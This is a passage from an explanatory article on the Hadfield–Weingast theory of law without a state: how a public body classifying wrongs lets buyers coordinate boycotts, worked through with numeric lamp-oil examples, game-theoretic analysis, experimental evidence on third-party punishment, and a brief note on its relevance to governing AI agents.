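# Public classification of conduct and decentralized enforcement of rules

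## Enforcing rules when no central body does the punishing

Decentralized enforcement is the punishment of wrongdoing by many separate parties, each of whom decides alone whether to take part. For example, neighbours may stop speaking to a thief, or firms may refuse credit to a known defaulter. Lawyers, economists and political scientists study it because it bears on whether law can exist without a state behind it. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) surveyed the writing on law in several fields and found that it repeatedly assumed either that a government able to punish already exists or that people have a built-in taste for fairness. They proposed that order can hold without either if a public body says which acts are wrongful and ordinary people do the punishing.

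A trader sells lamp oil to households in a town with no court or constable. One week the trader gives a customer less oil than the customer paid for. The customer can buy elsewhere, but one lost sale costs the trader less than the cheating brought in. If several households stayed away for a week, the trader would lose more than the missing oil was worth and would have a reason to stop. Whether the trader is punished therefore depends on households that the trader has never harmed.

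Each household that boycotts the trader imposes a sanction, which is any harm or loss imposed on someone in response to an act, from a cutting remark to expulsion or force. A sanction imposed by someone other than the victim is third-party punishment. Enough households will join the boycott only if they agree on which acts call for one, which is a coordination problem, and if each has enough reason to go a week without oil, which is an incentive problem. A town can solve one problem and not the other, but the two are easy to confuse because failing at either leaves the trader unpunished.

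### Agreeing on which acts to punish

Suppose the trader does two doubtful things in different weeks of the same month, delivering late to one household and giving short measure to another. Ruth and Omar, two other customers, can each go without oil for only one week. Each has to decide in advance, without talking to the other, which kind of act to boycott over. The trader feels the boycott only if both stay away in the same week. Staying away lowers a customer's own payoff by 1, and a successful boycott adds 3 to each of their payoffs because the trader deals more carefully with everyone afterwards. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

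| | Omar boycotts over late delivery | Omar boycotts over short measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth boycotts over late delivery** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Ruth boycotts over short measure** | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

The two cells where they match are equilibria, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own conduct. If Omar boycotts over short measure, for example, Ruth does best by joining him. Buying as usual is also an equilibrium when each expects the other to keep buying, because it yields 0 and a lone boycotter gets −1. The payoffs give no reason to choose short measure over late delivery. If each tossed a coin to decide between them, they would match half the time and average 0.5 each, well below the 2 they get from matching. People sometimes match because one option stands out (a focal point), but they cannot count on it.

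The table shows a pure coordination game, in which the players' interests coincide completely, which is seldom true of real customers. Omar may keep an inn that loses an evening's trade when oil arrives late, while Ruth buys in bulk and barely notices a delay but cares about getting the full quantity. If the town's shared list of wrongs covers too few of Omar's complaints, he may prefer no boycotts to boycotts over other people's grievances. Hadfield and Weingast make this point against earlier game-theoretic accounts of law and build it into their own model of two buyers and a seller.

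Even customers who agree in private can fail to act. Ruth may know that Omar thinks giving short measure is wrong and still buy oil from a seller who does it, because she is not sure Omar expects her to stay away, and he will not go without oil if he doubts that she will. They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows the fact. In its example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that nobody else does. Once a student says it out loud, they all know that they all know.

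A public announcement can change what people do even when everyone already knows what it says. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, diners have barbecue sauce on their faces and cannot see their own. Suppose there are two messy diners. Each sees the other, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and promises to keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped it off. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped at once if they had seen only clean faces, so the other must have seen a messy face, which can only be their own. Both wipe at the second ring. This reasoning was possible because the announcement showed each diner that the other knew somebody was messy. A ruling on short measure, read out in the market square, can work the same way on households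 that already disapproved privately.

### Making punishment worth its cost

Now suppose the town has settled on short measure. Ruth's household is one of ten that the trader has not cheated, and any four of the ten can make the cheating unprofitable by staying away. The costs and benefits are the same as before. Ruth's payoff depends on what the other nine do.

| | Two or fewer others boycott | Exactly three others boycott | Four or more others boycott |
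|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth boycotts** | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ruth buys as usual** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ruth does best in the bottom right-hand cell, where she free rides on other people's punishing and gets honest measure without missing a week's oil. Her boycott makes a difference only if exactly three others join, and in both other columns she gains by buying. Every household faces the same payoffs and would like to be one of the six that the boycott doesn't need. In equilibrium, either four households boycott and six buy, or nobody boycotts. There are 210 ways to pick the four.

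This kind of free riding disappears if a boycott needs everyone to take part, because it then fails if even one person drops out. Hadfield and Weingast's model has two buyers, and a boycott needs both. This keeps the model simple, but it leaves out towns where a boycott can succeed without every household.

People free ride on each other's punishment, at least in some places. *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) reports an experiment with 516 participants at universities in Newcastle, Britain, and Sonipat, India. Two players chose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other, and either one or three onlookers could pay to take points away from them. The game was anonymous and played only once, so onlookers had nothing material to gain from punishing. In Newcastle, a lone onlooker punished people who exploited a cooperative partner at 95% of the rate the players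 expected. With three onlookers, each punished at only 55% of the expected rate.

Three onlookers together reduced the gains from exploitation more than a single onlooker did, although each punished less readily. With one onlooker, exploiting a cooperative partner left a Newcastle player with about 76 points on average, against 70 for cooperating in return. With three, the averages were 66 and 68, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a further version, the three onlookers could also punish one another, including for failing to punish. Each then punished exploiters more readily, at about 80% of the expected rate, and exploiting a partner left a player worse off than cooperating, with 58 points against 64.

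In Sonipat, Kamei and colleagues found that punishment was weaker overall and that adding onlookers had no discernible effect on how much each one punished. Exploiting a partner still earned the most, even when onlookers could punish each other. So a remedy that works in one population may do little in another. The experiment also mostly did not test the coordination problem, because one act in the game was the obvious candidate for a wrong. If households disagree about whether late delivery is wrong, they will also disagree about who has failed to punish it.

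Hostility towards people who leave punishing to others also exists outside laboratories. Among the Turkana of Kenya, informal sanctions from peers sustain participation in dangerous warfare with other ethnic groups. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, presented Turkana subjects with short invented scenarios and found punitive feeling towards people who let others do the sanctioning and towards those who sanction irresponsibly. These are reactions to stories, so they are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour. They also leave a regress, because somebody has to take on the burden of punishing the non-punishers, and everyone else can free ride on that. Telling a responsible sanction from an irresponsible one also presumably requires some agreement on which acts deserve a sanction. Peer pressure to punish can therefore ease the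 incentive problem, but only where the group has already partly solved the coordination problem.

### Classifications, norms and rules

"Short measure is wrongful" is a classification, a label on a kind of act. Hadfield and Weingast took the term from machine learning, where a classifier is a function that sorts data into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. In *Alignment is social*, a talk on AI alignment, Hadfield (2025) uses "normative" in a similarly minimal sense, to describe any system that labels some actions as okay and others as not okay.

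A norm or rule combines a label for conduct with an expectation about its consequences, such as that a trader who gives short measure will lose customers. People tend to call it a norm if the label grew out of practice and a rule if somebody laid it down. The label can outlast the expectation. A town might keep an ordinance against selling oil on holy days long after people stopped caring about it, and a newcomer who studied only the ordinances would predict the town's behaviour badly. A wrong may therefore go unpunished because people have no shared label for it, or because they have one but no longer expect each other to act on it.

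In a small group, a classification can emerge without anyone issuing it. Hadfield describes people talking around a fire or under a tree about who behaved badly, until the talk settles into a pattern that members can predict. As the group grows, its members specialize, newcomers arrive, and people do things that the old conversations never covered. On Hadfield's account, the group then starts to need an identifiable body, such as elders or a headman, to settle what is acceptable. This is a very broad sketch of human history, and some groups surely took other routes. In the oil trade, for example, a trader might begin selling a cheap blend of oil and fat, which the town has no custom of treating as either cheating or fair dealing. Custom might take years to settle the question, while a council of elders could do it in an afternoon. The elders could also deliberately reverse an old label, which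 is hard to do by custom alone.

A classification institution is the body or procedure that a group treats as the authority on which acts are wrongful. It need not punish anyone itself. For Hadfield, it is authoritative only because it is common knowledge that everybody else looks to it when deciding whom to punish. Elders can therefore have authority without guards, and a panel of learned judges has none if nobody expects anybody to heed it. Relying on one body is risky because a mistaken or corrupt ruling can misdirect every household at once, whereas errors in gossip tend to mislead only some households at a time.

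### What makes a classification legible

A classification is legible when the people who must act on it can find it, apply it, and expect others to apply it the same way. A ruling in the elders' private notebook fails because nobody else can look it up. A notice on the market gate that reads "traders shall deal fairly" is easy to find, but it won't settle Ruth and Omar's disagreement about late delivery. If the notice instead defined short measure as anything less than the town's brass pint, they could both check whether a trader had given it. But if the elders sent that rule to each household in a sealed letter, nobody would know whether the others had opened theirs, so nobody could count on others to apply it.

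Hadfield and Weingast add that the body should publish its principles or past decisions so that people can predict how it will treat a new case, and that the group needs a recognized way to resolve ambiguity. They also argue that this kind of enforcement is easily disrupted by noise, because a boycotter has to predict the ruling and be confident that others predict the same one.

Small doubts about how each household will read a ruling can add up to prevent a boycott. With the payoffs above, Ruth loses 1 by staying away and gains 3 if the boycott succeeds, so she should join only if she thinks the chance of success is above one in three. Suppose the boycott needs nine other households, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of reading the ruling as she does and joining. The chance that all nine join is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, which is just enough. If it needs eleven others, the chance is about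 0.31, and Ruth should keep buying even though she has no doubt that the trader broke the rule. If the ruling were clear enough to raise each household's chance to 0.99, the chance that all eleven join would be about 0.90.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying or contracting, with little supervision. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that deployment of such agents rose sharply in 2025 and kept its momentum into early 2026, while ways of governing them were only beginning to emerge. Many agents will deal with agents that belong to strangers, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) anticipates a high frequency and volume of these transactions. Courts that take months over one complaint cannot keep up, and neither can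 the police. Relying on the agents' good intentions is also unsafe because, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, current training methods leave an agent's goals opaque. But agents can still refuse to deal with a cheat, as the households could. The cheat could lose a great deal if thousands of agents refused, though very little if only one did. For that many to refuse, agents built by different companies would have to treat the same acts as wrongful, and each would need a reason to pass up a profitable trade with a cheat that had never harmed it.

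## The Hadfield–Weingast model, worked through with numbers

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, built a model to find out whether customers who care only about their own purchases would punish a seller for cheating somebody else. They showed that such customers can, provided that a public body rules on what counts as cheating and its rulings suit each of them well enough. This is an existence proof for one simple market, and it leaves open how many real markets resemble it. An earlier draft with the same title (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) goes further by working out how the first boycott could begin.

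The draft starts from three axioms about what makes an order legal. First, people's behaviour follows a classification of acts as wrongful or not wrongful, and they mostly avoid the wrongful ones. Second, an identifiable body chose the labels deliberately, which separates law from custom. Third, wrongful acts carry a penalty, though it can be as mild as a neighbour's disapproval or a guilty conscience. The axioms don't require a state, or even a court. In the published article, Hadfield and Weingast cut them to two conditions: an identifiable body deliberately supplies the labels, and people give up wrongful acts to a significant extent because of the labels. They moved penalties out of the definition and into the market they modelled. Both lists are only minimum requirements, since a tyrant's orders could meet them and Hadfield and Weingast don't want to call every tyranny a legal order.

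### Two buyers and a trader

Ruth and Omar each buy lamp oil from the same trader once a month, indefinitely. Good oil is worth V = 100 to a buyer, who pays the price P = 60 in advance. Supplying it costs the trader c = 35. Each month, with probability θ = 0.2, the trader has a chance to save that 35 on Ruth's order by taking a shortcut that leaves her with something worthless. The same goes for Omar's order. Everyone values money due next month at δ = 0.9 times the same amount today. When the trader cheats one buyer, the other loses nothing and doesn't mind.

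If the trader cheats at every opportunity, a buyer still gets good oil 80% of the time, so an average purchase is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20. A buyer is therefore better off buying than going without, and gives up 20 for each month of boycott. If the trader never cheated, the same purchase would be worth 40.

Everyone can see what the trader delivered, so the buyers can disagree only about whether it was wrong. This is a generous assumption, since many real disputes are about what happened. Each buyer judges deliveries by an idiosyncratic logic, written I, which takes in the date, the quality, the packaging, past dealings and anything else that matters to that buyer. Nobody else can reproduce this logic with reasonable effort. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a manufacturer that has found a way to operate with very little inventory, and so is badly hurt by a delay that would hardly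 affect any other customer.

The buyers can't base a boycott on these private judgments. Neither Ruth nor the trader knows beforehand what Omar will consider a wrong, so the trader can't know what to avoid. Announcing Omar's grievances as they arise wouldn't help, because the trader would learn of each one too late.

The two buyers can base a boycott of the seller on a common logic, written R, which is the public procedure of a body such as the town's elders, a merchants' guild or a court. R classifies each delivery to either buyer as wrongful or not wrongful, and everyone can work out in advance how it will probably treat a new case. In the published article, a buyer who feels wronged complains to the body, which then announces whether the delivery was wrongful under R and has no other power.

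R won't match anyone's private judgment exactly. Convergence, written r, is the share of the deliveries Omar privately regards as wrongs that R also condemns. If the trader avoids everything R condemns, Omar's average purchase is worth 20 + 20r. With r = 0.5, he gets 30, halfway between the value of buying from a cheat and that of buying from a perfectly honest trader. Hadfield and Weingast leave out the opposite error, in which R condemns a delivery that satisfied the buyer. They assume that a satisfied buyer keeps quiet, although they acknowledge in the draft that a real one might threaten a boycott to extort something from the seller.

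### Why one boycotter is too few

Cheating one buyer saves the trader 35 this month. Each customer who stays away next month costs the trader 60 − 35 = 25 in profit, which is worth 22.5 today. Cheating is therefore profitable only if at most one customer stays away.

| | Profit this month | Next month's profit, in today's money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trader is honest and both buy again** | 50 | 45 | 95 |
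| **Trader cheats one buyer, who boycotts alone** | 85 | 22.5 | 107.5 |
| **Trader cheats one buyer and both boycott** | 85 | 0 | 85 |

In general, a lone boycott fails if c is greater than δ(P − c), or c > δP/(1 + δ). A joint boycott works if c is less than 2δ(P − c), or c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ). With these numbers, a joint boycott works where a lone one fails if c is between about 28.4 and 38.6. If c were 20, the cheated buyer alone could deter the trader, and if it were 45, even the loss of both customers for a month would not deter the trader.

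The lower limit depends on the assumption that boycotts last one month. If Ruth stayed away for two months, the trader would lose 22.5 + 20.25 = 42.75, which is more than the 35 that cheating saves. Hadfield and Weingast defend joint action as often cheaper or more effective. A one-month boycott by two buyers hurts the trader more than a two-month boycott by one, because the trader discounts the second month. A joint boycott can also protect both buyers, whereas a lone boycotter can at best protect herself.

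### How well the rules must suit each buyer

In the draft, one buyer starts the boycott and the other decides whether to join. After the trader cheats someone, Ruth stays away in month 1, announces that she is acting under the elders' rules, and stays away again in month 2. Nothing changes unless Omar joins her in month 2. If he does, everyone expects joint boycotts from then on, and the trader stops doing anything that R condemns.

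If Omar joins, he gives up the 20 he would have gained from buying in month 2. In return, every later purchase is worth 20r more to him. A payment of 1 every month, starting next month, is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 today, so his gain is 9 × 20r = 180r. He should join if 180r is at least 20, so r must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. This means he should support the elders even if they overlook eight out of nine of his grievances.

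The general condition is r ≥ K(1 − δ)/δ, where K = (1 − θ)/θ − P/(θV), or equivalently K = ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV). In the second form, the numerator is the average gain from buying from a trader who cheats at every chance, and the denominator is the value that cheating destroys in an average month. Both are 20 here, so K is 1. More frequent cheating lowers K and makes a buyer less choosy about the rules.

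Ruth needs more than Omar because she has to boycott for two months, and in the second she doesn't know whether he will join. This costs her 20 + 18 = 38 in today's money. Her gains, worth 162r today, begin in month 3 and only if he joins. She should start if 162pr is at least 38, where p is the probability she gives to his joining. In general, her condition is r ≥ (1/p)K(1 − δ²)/δ².

| Ruth's estimate of the chance that Omar joins (p) | Convergence she needs (r) |
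|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 1.17, which is impossible |

If p is below about 0.23, Ruth won't start a boycott even under rules that match her judgment perfectly. A town can therefore go without boycotts even when the elders' rules would suit everyone. For example, if R covered 60% of each buyer's grievances, both buyers would gain 12 a month from enforcing it, but Ruth would do nothing if she put Omar's chance of joining at 0.3. Picking rules that favour her wouldn't solve this, because they would raise her own r but make Omar less likely to join.

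Customers are less willing to join when they are impatient. At δ = 0.5, Omar would join only if R covered all his grievances, and Ruth would need a convergence of 3 even if she were certain he would join. Expecting to leave town soon has much the same effect.

The published article has no opening move, because Hadfield and Weingast suppose that both buyers already boycott for a month whenever the trader does something to either of them that R condemns. They ask whether the buyers would keep doing so. Each buyer then faces Omar's condition, r ≥ K(1 − δ)/δ, but the threshold rises to K(1 − δ)/(δ(1 − ρ)) if the buyer thinks there is a probability ρ that the other will fail to boycott. This threshold is about 0.14 at ρ = 0.2 and only 0.22 at ρ = 0.5. The threshold for keeping an arrangement going is therefore much lower than for starting one, where the same 50% doubt raised Ruth's requirement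 to 0.47. The arrangement also depends on the trader's beliefs. A trader who thought each buyer only 70% likely to stay away would expect to lose 31.5 next month, and would cheat to save 35.

### Why a buyer carries out the threat

Suppose the arrangement is running and the trader breaks R by giving Ruth short measure. Omar has lost nothing. If he stays away, he will lose 20, Ruth won't get her oil back, and the trader will still stand to gain as much from cheating next time. Although the threat was useful, carrying it out seems pointless, and a trader who realizes this will ignore the threat.

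Game theorists usually repair such a threat by adding further threats. Others punish Omar if he fails to punish the trader, they punish anyone who fails to punish Omar, and so on. Milgrom, North and Weingast used this device in an earlier model of medieval trade. In the draft, Hadfield and Weingast reject it because it's hard to find any reason for the later punishments except that the strategy calls for them, and because it presupposes agreement about who deserves punishment, which buyers with private logics don't have. In the published article they add that the trader, the only other party in the market, gains nothing from honest dealing and so has no reason to help discipline a buyer.

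The point about agreement is weaker than the others, because once the town has R, the elders could rule that buying from a condemned trader is itself wrongful. But someone would still need a reason to act on that ruling, so the regress remains.

Hadfield and Weingast's alternative depends on neither buyer knowing how well R suits the other. R may stop suiting Omar, in the draft because his needs change, and in the published article because new rulings show him that R was never as close to his own judgment as he had thought. Everyone believes that a buyer boycotts if, and only if, R still serves that buyer well enough. So if Omar boycotts, Ruth and the trader go on believing that he supports R, but if he buys as usual, they conclude that he no longer supports it. Ruth then stops boycotting, because she would be boycotting alone, and the trader is free to cheat them both.

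A boycott therefore signals that R still serves the boycotter. Suppose R covers half of Omar's grievances. If he buys this month, he gains 20 but loses 10 in every later month, a total loss of 90 in today's terms. He boycotts to keep the trader honest with him in the future, regardless of his feelings about Ruth.

The proof first shows that, given these beliefs, a buyer whose convergence is above the threshold does better by boycotting, as Omar just calculated. It then shows that if buyers behave this way, only a buyer whose convergence has fallen below the threshold would skip a boycott, so others are right to infer this from an absence. Game theorists call this a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which everyone does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with what everyone does.

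In practice Omar still suffers for failing to punish, much as he would under the device that Hadfield and Weingast reject, but nobody has to go to any trouble to make him suffer. Ruth makes him worse off by going back to buying oil, which she prefers once she expects no help, and this removes the regress.

It also makes the arrangement fragile, because a single absence ends it permanently. If Omar was ill that month or misread the ruling, Ruth draws the wrong conclusion and both lose their protection. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that the inference is sound only if everyone classifies each act the same way. They suggest that buyers might wait for several failed boycotts before giving up, but they don't prove it. They think such a body needs to be clear, neutral and predictable, partly because people may misread its rulings.

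Biologists have a different signalling explanation. According to *Punishment* (2019), a review of the field, recent theory indicates that people who punish on behalf of others may benefit later if future partners know their reputation. That signal is about the punisher, whereas the signal in Hadfield and Weingast's model is about the rules, and Omar gains nothing from others' good opinion of his character. A real boycotter could have both motives, and an observer would find it hard to tell them apart.

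### More buyers than the boycott needs

In a town of fifty, unlike a market of two, Omar can leave the boycott to others. Hadfield and Weingast list this free riding among the problems that their model doesn't address. They conjecture that a buyer who stays out of a successful boycott still loses something, because the others become less confident that the rules have support. They expect the arrangement to survive if only a few people can punish any one offence, since each person's choice then visibly affects what the rest believe.

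In the oil market example, this conjecture is a strong assumption. Suppose enough people will boycott whether or not Omar does. His only gain from joining is to avoid the risk that his absence convinces the others to give up. If the probability of that is q, he should accept the loss of 20 as long as q × 180r is at least 20. With r = 0.5, q must be at least 0.22. With two buyers, q is 1, but in a town of fifty, where a single absence may pass unnoticed, q could easily be below 0.01, and Omar would then have no reason to boycott under the model.

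Hadfield and Weingast draw support from an evolutionary model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. People meet in groups of 18, where each can bear a cost to benefit everyone. Before they start, those willing to punish shirkers send a costly signal. They punish only if at least τ others have signalled too. The total cost of punishing also falls as more people join in. In the main version, four punishers together bear a quarter of what one would bear alone. Successful strategies then spread through the population.

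Punishment survives free riding here because some groups contain exactly τ + 1 punishers. If one of them dropped out, punishment would stop and everyone, including the dropout, would lose the benefits of cooperation. In groups with more punishers than that, a punisher does better by dropping out, and in groups with fewer, the signallers have wasted their money. The population settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers where these gains and losses balance. Most of the free riders remain alongside the punishers, just as four boycotting households could coexist with six who kept buying oil.

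The problem of getting punishment started also reappears. If group members are unrelated, a population without punishers is stable too, and a few newcomers who punish will die out. Boyd and colleagues got punishment to spread from rarity by assuming that group members are slightly related, at about the level they estimate for human foraging groups, and that cooperation yields four times its cost. Punishment then spreads for thresholds up to three, at which four people out of 18 must be willing to punish. This achieves about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would bring. Punishment can also spread in groups of 72 if cooperation is somewhat more valuable.

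This only partly supports the conjecture. In Boyd and colleagues' model, people can count the willing punishers before anyone acts, whereas Omar has to guess. The only possible wrong in their groups is failing to contribute, so nobody needs a body like the elders. The model also assumes that only shirkers are punished. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that the strategy fails to spread once shirkers can retaliate. Retaliation is also possible in the oil trade, where a trader could refuse credit to whoever led the last boycott.

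A later evolutionary model, presented in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), does include a judging body. This institution has no force of its own, but it maintains agreement about people's reputations, and its followers carry out the punishment. The arrangement resembles outlawry, in which a ruling leaves an offender at the mercy of everyone else. Members pay for the institution through taxes. Hadfield and Weingast, by contrast, assume that consulting R costs nothing, so their buyers face no second temptation to free ride by letting others pay for the elders.

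### What people do in experiments

Economists usually study costly punishment with a public goods game. In the version used in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the players. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 units. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and each of the others gets 24. The players then see one another's contributions and can pay to take units away from each other.

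In their 2002 experiments, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter moved players into new groups every round so that a punisher would not meet the same free rider again. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that players in these and similar experiments still frequently punished free riders at their own expense. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at the free riders. The signalling motive can't explain it, because these players would not stay with their group. Such experiments therefore suggest that Hadfield and Weingast's model relies more on self-interest than it needs to, since a boycott is easier to sustain if some customers enjoy punishing cheats.

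The broad finding that groups with sanctions do well has held up. An experiment published in 2006 let 84 participants choose between groups with and without the power to reward and punish one another, and the groups with sanctions outgrew and outperformed the others. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). Five met every criterion the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. The other two produced weaker results in the same direction.

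Whether punishment leaves people better off depends heavily on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 versions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. In the oil market this question hardly arises, because a trader who believes the threat never cheats and the buyers never have to boycott. Players in the laboratory do punish, and this can reduce payoffs by more than the better behaviour raises them.

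*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment that directly creates the temptation to leave punishing to others. One player can steal half of what each of three others has. Any one victim can recover everything for all three at a personal cost, so each would rather that another did it. Even so, the researchers concluded that a taste for punishing, money and unspoken coordination together promoted cooperation.

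Hadfield and Weingast's market is closer to the opposite case, in which one punisher achieves little. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, put undergraduates into groups of ten where the effect of punishment depended on how many joined in. The players were anonymous but could message each other. After ten rounds, each group passed its experience to the next through written advice or members who stayed on. Successive groups got better at coordinating punishment. This supports the idea that people can learn to act together, though each person's part was probably still easy to see in a group of ten who could message each other.

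Experiments have also tested the device that Hadfield and Weingast rejected, which is punishing people who fail to punish. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012), allowing this made no significant difference when players punished one another directly. When players could instead pay into a fund that punished on their behalf, allowing it led more of them to use the fund and fewer to shirk, though the group's overall efficiency fell. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, likewise read earlier studies as suggesting that stable cooperation depends on a common fund that also punishes people who don't pay into it. Such a fund is a small central enforcer, so the results fit Hadfield and Weingast's suggestion that free riding may be a key reason why states took over the use of force. They also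 count against relying on boycotts alone in a large population.

People also punish for reasons that have little to do with any shared rule. In *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* (2023), outsiders punished people unlike themselves 35.6% of the time and people like themselves 33.2% of the time, whether or not the target had free-ridden. The difference is small, but it means that some sanctions carry no information about the rules.

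People sometimes enforce rules that harm them, which is a more serious problem for the signalling account. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports a game in which contributing to the group was inefficient, but the power to punish still helped to enforce contributions. Ruth and Omar would abandon rules like that, because their convergence would be too low to justify a month without oil. If real customers keep enforcing bad rules out of habit or fear of each other, Ruth can infer much less from Omar's boycott about whether the elders' rules still serve him.

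## What the model requires of the body that classifies conduct

Hadfield and Weingast's proof works for a body whose rules cover both buyers, cost nothing to consult, give one answer in every case and never change. In the draft of *What is Law?*, they also argue that such a body would probably have further properties, such as abstract rules and open hearings, because these would help it win and keep buyers' support. They call the whole set legal attributes. The arguments for the further properties are informal, and a proof that one set of properties is enough doesn't show that a body lacking some of them would fail. In their 2014 survey, Hadfield and Weingast claim more than the proof allows when they write that order "can be achieved only if" the body has attributes of this kind.

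### Rules that cover both buyers

Generality, in its simplest sense, means that R applies to deliveries to both Omar and Ruth. If R protected only Ruth, Omar would have no incentive to join a boycott, because he would give up 20 and gain nothing.

Lawyers usually mean more by generality, namely that rules are stated in abstract terms and single out nobody by name. Hadfield and Weingast only conjecture that a lasting R would look like this. Omar's judgments are private, so he would learn little about his own complaints from a bare list of past rulings on Ruth's oil. A rule against delivering less than the seller promised is more likely to cover them. The two buyers will also agree about some acts, such as a complete failure to deliver, and treating both buyers alike in those cases makes Omar more likely to join. However, abstract wording leaves more room for disagreement about how to apply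 it.

### One answer, and someone to give it

The proof assumes that R is clear and that its answers are unique. Hadfield and Weingast say they have shown only that these conditions are sufficient, and they conjecture that boycotts could survive some ambiguity.

Even a rule as precise as the brass pint can leave a question open. Oil shrinks in the cold, so a pint poured on a winter morning contains slightly more oil than one poured on a summer afternoon. Ruth thinks the trader should top up the summer pint and Omar doesn't. Both readings are reasonable, but a boycott fails if buyers act on different ones. Two respected panels of elders wouldn't help if they disagreed too. The town needs one arbiter whose ruling everyone knows to be final. Hadfield and Weingast call this authoritative stewardship and suggest that it is why established legal systems usually have a single supreme court. The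 rules can be complicated, and people can misapply them, as long as everyone knows who settles the matter.

If the trader misreads a rule that both buyers read correctly, the boycott goes ahead and the arrangement survives. Suppose R covers half of each buyer's grievances, but the trader fails to recognize a fifth of the acts R condemns. Omar is then safe from 40% of his grievances instead of 50%, and he occasionally spends a month without oil. His average month is worth about 27, compared with 30 if the trader made no mistakes and 20 if nobody enforced anything.

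A disagreement between the buyers does more damage, because Ruth can no longer conclude from Omar's absence that he has withdrawn his support. Suppose she had thought there was a 5% chance that he had withdrawn it. If Omar might also skip one boycott in five because he misread the ruling, his absence raises her estimate only to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%. Her estimate would reach 87% only after three absences in a row, and she would have boycotted alone each time. Omar also has less reason to boycott, since he can buy oil and appear to have made an honest mistake.

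Hadfield and Weingast expect sharp limits on this kind of ambiguity. They cite as evidence the many historical settings in which people set up a single authority to classify conduct. But they chose those settings because order apparently held there, so the examples can't show how often bodies with vaguer rules survived.

### Why the elders can't simply answer questions

In a market of two buyers and one trader, the elders could rule by intuition, and anyone in doubt could ask them beforehand. Hadfield and Weingast concede that this might satisfy the model, but they object that it would be expensive in practice and that a single body would eventually be unable to keep up as the number of buyers and sellers grew. Asking also exposes private information. If Omar wanted to know whether a late delivery of oil before a wedding feast would count as a wrong, he would have to describe his plans for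 the feast, even though the oil might well arrive on time.

They conclude that R should consist of impersonal reasoning, meaning that the same facts lead to the same answer whoever works through them. Buyers can then predict most rulings themselves or hire an expert, provided that another expert would give the same advice. This is their interpretation of the model, and they haven't proved it. If answers became very cheap, the objections about cost and capacity would be much weaker, but the one about privacy would remain. Private answers would also leave Ruth unsure what the elders had told Omar. Publishing the answers would tell her, but would expose even more about the people who asked.

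Impersonal reasoning may matter less in politics than in the oil trade. In *The logic of commitment*, Paul Gowder imagines a country without independent judges where the public trusts one newspaper editor. Whenever the editor condemns a government policy as unconstitutional, people punish the politicians unless they withdraw it. The public could coordinate on the editor's personal judgment even if there were no law on the matter. The politicians can back down once they hear the verdict, whereas the oil trader has to know what the elders will condemn before deciding whether to cheat. Gowder limits the example to extra restraints on government, because officials who use force on citizens need specific public laws that already exist.

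Hadfield and Weingast infer from the requirement of impersonal reasoning that the people who apply R must be neutral and have no interest in the outcome. Ruth therefore couldn't offer her own judgment as the town's R, even if she could explain it to Omar and it suited him. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had made a similar practical argument for neutral courts, that people can't usefully guide their conduct by the law if courts decide cases on other grounds. In the model, bias does harm by making rulings harder to predict, which is a better argument against erratic favouritism than against consistent favouritism. If the elders always side with their cousins, everyone can predict the result, and boycotts will continue unless the bias leaves too few of Ruth's or Omar's grievances covered.

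### Hearings and published reasons

The proof assumes that everyone can consult R, and Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that the body would also hold open hearings and explain its decisions. The body can't list every wrong in advance, because buyers' circumstances are private and some haven't arisen yet, so R must contain principles that people can extend to new cases. Hadfield and Weingast compare this to the traditional view of English common law, in which judges find law that existing principles already imply.

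Before supporting R, Omar has to work out privately how it would treat his own unusual circumstances. If a dispute arises later, he needs a chance to present facts only he knows and argue for the ruling he expected. Hearing the elders' reasons also helps Ruth predict the next ruling. There would be little need for this in a town where everyone already agreed on what counts as cheating.

### Why enforcers need rules to last longer

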